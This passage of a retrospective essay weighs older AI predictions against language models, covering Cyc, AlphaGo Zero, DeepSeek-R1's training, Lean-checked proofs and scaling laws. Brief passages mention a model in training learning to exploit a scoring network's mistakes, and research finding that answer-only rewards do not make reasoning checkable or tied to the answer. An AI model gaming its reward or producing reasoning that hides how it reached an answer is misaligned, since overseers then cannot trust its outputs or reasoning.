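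Kapor could therefore still win the bet, but his main argument has held up badly. He thought a machine without human experience could not talk convincingly about human life, and language models can now do so for at least 15 minutes. This doesn't settle his separate claim about understanding, because a model can describe hunger without ever having been hungry.

### What a body is still needed for

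In Brooks, Venter and Kurzweil (2005), *Biocomputation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also said that machines fell far short of real organisms in robustness and performance, even though researchers had borrowed many ideas from biology. He suspected that researchers were missing some way of explaining what living systems do, but he did not think it would take new physics or chemistry.

Robots improved much more slowly than systems that work with text. One likely reason is that the web is full of text, but people rarely record the forces their fingers apply in tasks such as tying a shoelace. Kapor was right that reading cannot replace practice for physical tasks.

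General language models have begun to make progress even on physical tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from web images and text and training it further on records of robots at work. RT-2 could then write out a robot's movements in much the same way as it wrote words. General language models can now control simulated humanoid robots with partial success, although a simulation leaves out much of what makes real homes and factories difficult. Machines learned language first, and some of the same models are now learning to control bodies. People who thought intelligence had to start with a body had expected the reverse, with language growing out of physical skill.

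### Fluid thinking from a one-way network

Douglas Hofstadter's doubts came from his experience of programming. When he started around 1960, one typing mistake could ruin a program, and a program that ran did exactly what the programmer had written, even if the programmer had meant something else. Human thought seemed to be the opposite, because people constantly stretch their concepts to fit new situations. Hofstadter studied this with small puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? The rule "replace the last letter with the next one" fails because nothing comes after *z*. Some people go back to *a* and answer *xya*. Others notice that *xyz* is like *abc* seen from the other end of the alphabet and answer *wyz*. Hofstadter thought that this ability to see one thing as another was central to intelligence.

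Hofstadter accepted that computers could become intelligent in principle, but he expected it to take hundreds of years to make such rigid systems behave fluidly. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said this belief had collapsed. It was shaken first by chess and Go programs, then by better translation, and then by systems that could give intelligible answers to hard questions. He now thought AI might soon be far more intelligent than people, and said, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it." The person who posted the transcript said Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

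The design of language models surprised Hofstadter most. While a model produces its next word, signals pass through its layers in one direction only. Hofstadter had written a book, *I Am a Strange Loop*, about the idea that a self arises when a mind loops back on itself, and he would never have expected deep thinking from a network without loops. Readers of the transcript pointed out that there is a loop of a kind, because the model adds each word to its input before it produces the next one. A network with 100 layers that generates 1,000 words one at a time sends signals through 100,000 layers in all. One reader compared this to writing down your thoughts and rereading them, though it is still a much narrower loop than Hofstadter had in mind.

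His old view was therefore wrong about how long fluid thinking would take, and probably about the kind of machine it needs, but not about the importance of fluid concepts. Language models handle misspellings, half-finished requests and odd comparisons far better than older programs did. They can do this because training has given them flexible ways of representing words and ideas, without anyone first having to work out a theory of fluid concepts.

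Hofstadter has moved less far on understanding. When GPT-3 was the leading model, he argued in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that neural networks were not conscious, though he called their achievements astonishing. In the 2023 interview he said that with GPT-4 it felt as if something there might deserve the word "I". Days later, in an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called it an illusion to think machines could replace human authors. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he had read GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and thought it was a travesty.

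Hofstadter was still frightened two years later. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a singularity was "very possible", although he could not say when. In about 1993 he wrote an essay titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" on whether our machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he wondered whether it should be 2033.

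### Software that breaks before it bends

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that faster computers would not help much because people were so bad at writing software. He accepted that the speed of computers was doubling about every year and a half, which would make them about a million times faster in thirty years. But programs seemed to be getting slower and more bloated. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index his files, and his new, much faster one had to run overnight to do the same job.

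Lanier thought the main problem was that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He argued that a program has to be exactly right, even though the world works more by statistics. Larger programs have more parts that must fit together exactly, and programmers in a hurry make this worse. If computers kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected maintaining them to take up nearly everyone's time, on "a planet of helpdesks". He later wrote in Cato Unbound that no other information structure people had known was brittle in this way.

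Lanier's account of software as brittle was a good description of programs that people write line by line. It did not apply to the learned weights of a neural network. A user can misspell half the words in a question to a language model and still get a sensible answer. Lanier did mention statistics, which turned out to be the alternative, but he made fun of the idea that a neural network might become intelligent if it grew big and fast enough. AI systems now write a good deal of ordinary software too, so brittle programs did not stop progress in the way he expected.

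This flexibility has drawbacks. When an ordinary program crashes, its user knows that something is wrong, but a language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. Small changes in instructions can also matter a great deal. GPT-4.5's pass rate in the Turing test fell from 73% to 36% when the prompt no longer gave it a persona.

Lanier wrote in 2000 that a program would certainly win the annual Turing test contest in the coming years. He objected that a machine can pass either because it has become cleverer or because people have lowered themselves to its level. He gave the example of people who borrow money they don't need to improve the credit ratings that software calculates for them. The Finnish judges who took slang as proof of a human author fit this explanation quite well. But it cannot explain code that passes its tests or a mathematical proof that a computer has checked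 and found valid, because people's generosity doesn't affect those results.

Lanier also thought that experience was real and that no outside measurement of a computer could capture it. He saw treating computers as deserving empathy as ultimately a matter of faith, and he chose not to do it. Kurzweil agreed in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that dismissing subjective experience was a mistake. Nothing language models have done since gives either man a reason to change his mind about this.

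### The experts who were not worried

Most AI researchers of the time had less philosophical reasons for doubt. In 2008 the president of their main professional association, the AAAI, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired it, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and more research on whether one could happen. The group that considered these questions also suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman gave few reasons for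 this confidence, and the main one seems to have been the pace of the field. They described that pace as graceful, though many researchers found it disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced an urgent problem.

No hard takeoff has happened, so the panel's conclusion about an intelligence explosion may yet prove right. But nobody could now support it by pointing to disappointing progress in AI, as people could in 2009.

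The panel was better on nearer-term problems. It worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to learn about individuals in depth and secretly act against them. It wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and methods for checking what complex systems might do. It also asked what would happen when machines seemed to care about people "when such feelings do not exist in reality". In asking this, the panel separated performance from understanding and assumed that a machine might become very convincing without feeling anything.

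### What sceptics argue now

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still argues mainly about how well AI systems perform. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), he replied to company leaders who had suggested that the singularity had arrived. He complained that they never defined it, and used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do, of which current systems could, by his count, do two at most. He also pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Marcus thinks that superintelligence is possible but unlikely this decade.

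Marcus's position is much narrower than Kapor's. He claims only that skill at some tasks does not bring skill at all of them, not that a machine must have a body before it can hold a conversation. Counts like his go out of date quickly, and AI has now proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. His point that progress is uneven is more durable, as the slow progress of robots suggests.

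The linguist Emily Bender has focused on whether machines understand language. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not help, because it had never connected the word "stick" with a stick. A language model today would give usable advice, so the example no longer works as a prediction about performance. Bender replies that people supply the meaning when they read the model's words, much as Yudkowsky had said about Cyc. How well this reply works depends on what "meaning" requires. If it requires contact with actual sticks, a model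 that has only seen text lacks it by definition, even when its advice is good.

In *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Denning combines several of the older objections. He doubts that all intelligence is computable, because nobody knows how to describe common sense or the background that people take for granted in a form that a computer can process. This was a serious problem for Cyc, whose staff had to write such descriptions. It is less serious for language models, which pick up a lot of common sense without anyone describing it.

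Denning also argues that language models cannot tell whether what they write is true. This is less of a problem when the answer can be checked automatically, as when a coding agent runs its program and gets an error, than in medical advice or a summary of a long report, where the reader may not notice a mistake.

Denning's last objection is about trust. He says that good engineering can make a machine reliable, but that machines cannot care about anything, and people want both reliability and care from a doctor or a close colleague. A Turing test could not settle whether a machine cares, because a machine that cared and one that only talked as if it did might send exactly the same messages.

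## Was the bottleneck data or reasoning?

Google's researchers thought AI mainly lacked text to learn from, Lenat and Hanson thought it lacked knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel thought it lacked a better way of thinking. People who held any of these views would have been surprised at some point since then.

### Knowledge that nobody typed in

From about 2018, AI companies pretrained neural networks on larger and larger collections of text. The resulting language models learned an enormous number of facts and a good deal of common sense without anyone entering them as rules.

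Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how Cyc's staff found common sense to enter. The staff might read, "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaced "head", they would know that it referred to the barn. The staff would therefore record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then look for a more general statement that was still usually true, such as that animals have heads. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a vast number of passages instead of being given such statements. Some of the passages are about horses and barns, and the model predicts better if its weights capture what horses and barns are like.

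Lenat doubted that text could supply all the common sense a machine needs, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. ChatGPT's mistakes in 2023 gave him some support. It gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. After stating that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, it also answered that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Today's models handle such questions easily. Text seldom states that cats breathe, but it often implies it, as when a vet describes a cat that stopped breathing.

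Pretraining would have surprised Lenat the most, because he thought a program could not learn much by reading until people had given it common sense. It would also have surprised Yudkowsky, who expected little from running neural networks on big computers. Hanson was wrong to dismiss learning from raw data, but right that an AI would have to inherit human knowledge in bulk. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes how much work goes into choosing what a model inherits, such as whether code should make up 5% or 15% of the training text. Google's PaLM 2 paper listed 18 authors for the section on data, more than for the one on architecture.

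### What happened to Cyc

In 2016 Lenat still expected machine learning to be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He told MIT Technology Review that excelling at chess and Go was very different from holding long conversations that lead people to make decisions about human life (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). Leading language models now hold such conversations every day without needing Cyc.

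By 2023 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat's company, Cycorp, had tried larger teams to enter knowledge faster, but total output generally fell because the work became less coherent. This was a serious disadvantage, since a company that pretrains a language model can use more text and more computers without coordinating thousands of people who write rules.

Cyc also had trouble reasoning with what it knew. It relied on more than 1,100 specialised programs, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Its general theorem prover could in principle handle any question, but Lenat said it had run out of time on more than a million requests in a row. The team had quietly switched the prover off about ten years before he said this.

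Cyc still has customers, and it can show every step behind a conclusion, which a language model cannot reliably do. But few other researchers built on it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that its closed, proprietary design may have been one reason. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little knowledge or hold it in the wrong form. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues still want to build a shared store of knowledge, which they describe in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

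Lenat wrote his 2023 paper with Gary Marcus shortly before he died. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls it partly an appeal to reconcile symbolic AI and language models. Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could catch a language model's false statements and generate billions of common-sense statements to train it on. The language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language so that people would not have to.

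In a first attempt, Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked roughly right, but it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled translation might give Cyc a useful start.

A better example came from medicine, where Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic used statistics to find links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of which were probably coincidences. Cyc then looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each link. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and implied that patients should also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records. Cyc found such explanations far faster when it was given a suggested link than when it had to come up with causes unguided.

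AI companies mostly gave language models other tools, such as search engines and programming languages. But Lenat and Marcus were right that a formal system can be very useful for checking a learned system's output, as mathematicians later found.

### Learning Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had begun by studying thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

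The program's neural network suggested moves for a given position and predicted who would win. A search algorithm used these suggestions to explore what might happen next, and usually found a better move than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the search gave it 60%, training pushed the network's figure towards 60%. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

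Apart from a small term that stops the weights from growing too large, training reduced this quantity for each position:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

The first part measures how far the predicted result *v* was from the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part is smallest when the network's probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a* matches the search's probability *π*(*a*).

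AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led the work, concluded from this result that algorithms matter much more than big data and huge amounts of computation. But AlphaGo Zero still needed a great deal of data, which it generated by playing itself.

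Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. People had spent centuries working out how to play Go well, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of that knowledge. Yudkowsky said he had argued that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". If ability came mainly from accumulated content, the best program should have started with the most human knowledge.

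He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But people can practise too, and they still needed centuries. He thought Hanson would now have to argue that facts about the real world were so hard to learn that even a program this fast could not pick them up quickly.

Hanson replied that he had always expected simple tools to beat people at particular tasks. Computers can sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people, using methods that work in many fields, and nobody thinks this makes them generally intelligent. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another impressive tool of this kind. He thought broad abilities would still require complicated combinations of many tools, and that the best evidence would come from systems with such abilities.

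Language models later provided some of that evidence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the argument also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used one simple design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialised programs. Their success counts against Hanson's expectation of complicated combinations. But the models also learned from a large amount of human writing, which supports his view that content matters.

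More complicated games gave mixed evidence, since human examples were helpful in some and unnecessary in others. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II began by learning from human games. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program through self-play from a random start, guided by hand-designed rewards, though 1a3orn mistakenly writes in a review of the debate that it also began with human games.

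AlphaGo Zero was evidence against the view that the best programs always need human data, but weaker evidence against Hanson, whose main claim was about broad abilities. A program can apply the rules of Go to find out who won, but no similar rules determine whether a letter of apology is tactful or a new drug is safe.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. It was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI gave few details of how it had trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

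DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and used reinforcement learning to produce a version called R1-Zero, without giving it any human reasoning to copy at this stage. Each training step worked like this:

1. The model received 32 questions, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and an instruction to reason before answering.
2. It wrote 16 separate attempts at each question, or 512 in all.
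3. A simple program scored them. It compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran computer code against a set of tests. It also gave credit for laying out the reasoning and the answer correctly.
4. The training procedure compared each attempt with the other 15 attempts at the same question.
5. It adjusted the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how much the model could change at once.

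The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt *i* an "advantage" *A*ᵢ, based on its reward *r*ᵢ:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while the other 12 earn none, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The adjustment is larger for right attempts because they are rarer.

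DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, far above the average for human competitors.

The attempts also became longer. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other methods, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not asked for any of this. Longer and more careful attempts were more often right, so training made them more common.

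R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the more polished model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and rewarded the model for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. It did use neural networks to score helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. The method therefore works best when a program can check the answer.

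Even then, a right answer does not guarantee good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether another model, given the reasoning but not the question, could tell which answer the reasoning supported. It concluded that rewarding only final answers does not ensure that the reasoning is easy to check or that it affects the answer.

R1-Zero's score rose fivefold without any new mathematics textbooks to train on, which would have surprised anyone who thought better reasoning required more text. The result fits Yudkowsky's belief that the way a mind thinks matters a great deal. He also thought researchers would first have to understand how deliberation works, but DeepSeek mostly rewarded right answers, and the model learned how to reach them through training.

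### Whether the training adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use the ones it already has more reliably. A common test is to give both the original model and the trained one many attempts at each problem and count the problems each solves at least once. If the original model can solve the same problems after enough attempts, training may only have made correct solutions more frequent.

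*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) applied this test to a small open-weight model, using 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning almost doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%.

The researchers also looked for the words that made the difference. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token. The original model wrote everything else.

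| Version of the model | Right on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| Original model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Original model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens in the mixed version, but this recovered 90.5% of the improvement:

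(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) ≈ 0.905

A small number of tokens can matter this much because each one changes what the model writes afterwards. The mixed attempts were nearly twice as long as the original model's. About three quarters of the changes that Zhang and colleagues examined in successful attempts were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made performance worse, so the trained model seems to have learned when a check was useful.

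Their results support the view that much of the ability was already there, at least in small models. The test with 256 attempts is less convincing than it looks, though. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem have about a 23% chance of including the right answer at least once. The original model did not guess at random, but some of its successes may have been lucky.

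Other researchers think the training can add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can get better at simple skills and then combine them into reasoning it could not produce before. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It has learned no new kind of step, but for most practical purposes it can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

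Training has trouble with problems the model never solves. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong and earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training stalls on the hardest problems, and reports that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training, can push the limit further. The limit therefore depends partly on how people organise the training and partly on what the model learned from text.

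### How much human text is left

Developers also had reason to look beyond pretraining because the supply of human-written text is limited. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of useful public text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. The true figure could plausibly be between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continued.

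Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens that year, a twentieth of the central estimate of the available text. If the amount of training text tripled every year, it would reach that estimate in less than three years. The data researchers of the 2000s saw that each improvement required many times more text, but the web was growing so fast that they had little reason to worry about running out.

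Reinforcement learning eases the data shortage in subjects with checkable answers, since a model can generate as many attempts as its developer can pay for. It helps much less with facts that nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory repairs its machines, which a model can't learn by practicing algebra.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is

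*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero when its input, *s*, is −2, −4 or any other negative even number. The hypothesis is that wherever else the function equals zero, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. If this is true, mathematicians would know much more about how prime numbers are distributed.

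Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language for mathematics, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. A computer could check it much faster, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

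Lean requires a reason for every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). Lean accepts this only if the proof refers to the definition of an even number and the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the brackets. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the previous ones. People do not have to trust the proof's author, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove and that the proof doesn't add extra assumptions.

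This is a major success for symbolic methods, though not the one Lenat hoped for. Cyc's theorem prover had to find its own chains of reasoning, while Lean only had to check one that Claude and Alpöge had found. Finding a proof is usually far harder than checking one. If a proof has 20 steps with 100 possible choices at each, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to search, but a checker only has to check the 20 steps it receives. A learned system can make the search manageable by suggesting steps that are likely to help.

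Mathematics also suits formal logic better than everyday life does. Lenat and Marcus explain that nearly all of Cyc's rules, such as "people love their children", are true only by default. If each step in an argument is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, a 20-step argument is only about 36% reliable (0.95²⁰). A mathematical proof with millions of correct steps is as reliable as a proof with one.

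A proof checker can also help with training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proof checkers, compilers and software tests as possible sources of reward. A model can practise on a theorem that nobody knows how to prove, because the checker can verify a proof without a known one to compare it with. In this respect mathematics is more like Go than like writing a letter, so Yudkowsky had some reason to think that the lesson of AlphaGo Zero would apply beyond board games.

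Other proofs from 2026 show that AI can be original and still depend on what people already know. In October OpenAI released an AI proof, with a formal version in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The committee of experts that accepted it said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof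 relied on.

### Why knowledge came first

General-purpose AI turned out to need data first and then training in reasoning. Pretraining had to come first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a good attempt once the model has made one. A network with random weights would have written gibberish in all 5.3 million of DeepSeek's attempts. But training on more text alone was a slow and expensive way to improve reasoning, which a model could also improve by learning from its own attempts.

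Lenat's plan followed a similar order, but he was wrong to think people would have to write the first part by hand. Yudkowsky was right that better reasoning could achieve much more with the same knowledge, but he did not expect that reasoning to come from rewarding a neural network that had learned to imitate human writing.

A Go program could learn without human examples because one side wins even when two untrained copies play each other at random. The program can therefore learn something from its first game. But random symbols almost never solve a mathematics problem, so a model had to be trained on a great deal of human writing before its attempts were good enough to learn from.

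## Did progress come from computing power or from insight?

Training on so much human writing takes enormous computers. Moravec, Kurzweil and Page would have expected this, but Yudkowsky would not. In November 2007, a blogger who had been watching talks from MIRI's Singularity Summit called the optimists there naive about AI, and thought it quite plausible that recent progress came mostly from Moore's law, the steady increase in what chips can do, and less from better algorithms. Researchers can now estimate how much each contributed, although their estimates vary widely.

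### Measuring the two

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its developers use a bigger model, more text and more computing power. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each token, and is essentially the compression score that Mahoney and Hutter used. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with this formula, known as a scaling law:

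*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, or parameters, in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to many training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable.

If α is 1/3, making the model eight times as large halves *A*/*N*^α but leaves *B*/*D*^β unchanged. A developer who enlarges only the model therefore gains less and less. Similarly, repeating old text adds to *D* but may help less than fresh text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

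The number of operations in a training run is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any extra computing power to make the model larger. Hoffmann's team found that the model and its training text should grow at the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing power should go toward a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of Kaplan's error that later researchers identified, including small test models and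 an incomplete count of parameters. Researchers still use the formula. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), for example, adds terms to it for AI-written text.

A better method changes the constants or exponents in the formula, so a model can reach the same loss with less computing power. Researchers can therefore measure insight in the same units as hardware. If a new method needs 10²¹ operations to reach the loss that an old one reached with 10²², it has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power at that scale.

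### How much computing power grew

Deep learning with large amounts of computing power had its first famous success in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that the most important thing about AlexNet was its use of graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network in a week than they otherwise could have. The basic training method was decades old. AlexNet was therefore the kind of success that Hanson credited to cheaper hardware.

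Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Moravec and Kurzweil expected computing power to grow because chips would keep getting cheaper, but most of this growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together these account for the fivefold annual growth (1.49 × 3.5 ≈ 5.2). At that rate, cheaper chips alone would have increased computing power only about elevenfold over six years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third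 quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

More computing power has not always produced a better model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspected that it lacked other companies' improvements in method. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains.

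### How much came from better methods

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computing power developers used grew about ten-million-fold. If every tenfold gain counts equally, better methods contributed 4.3 of the combined 11.3 tenfold gains, or 38%. The paper therefore concludes that better methods mattered less than computing power.

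Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved parts with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of neural network researchers commonly used for text before the transformer. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects would have given 21.7, so some of the effects evidently overlapped. Even with allowances for untested improvements, the total was less than 100.

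Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the computer. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−*a*) for the old network and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, where *b* is larger. The new network's advantage, measured in computing power, then grows as

*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a* is three quarters of *b*, this is *C*^(1/4), so using 10,000 times as much computing power makes the same invention worth ten times as much, even if nobody thinks of anything new.

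Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to about 10²² operations, roughly what a notable model of 2023 used in training but far less than the largest models used. They estimated that, at that scale, switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, correcting Kaplan's error a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else a 2.6-fold gain, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds the argument persuasive but warns against relying too heavily on one paper.

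If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the speed of progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. They describe a series of ever larger transformers of the same design. Compared with LSTMs, these appear to become 63% more efficient every year, but compared with ordinary transformers, they do not improve after the first model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until its developers have enough computing power to use it.

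### Better text

Some of what researchers had counted as better algorithms was really better training data, as Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with different combinations of methods and text from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick the pages that would help a model most.

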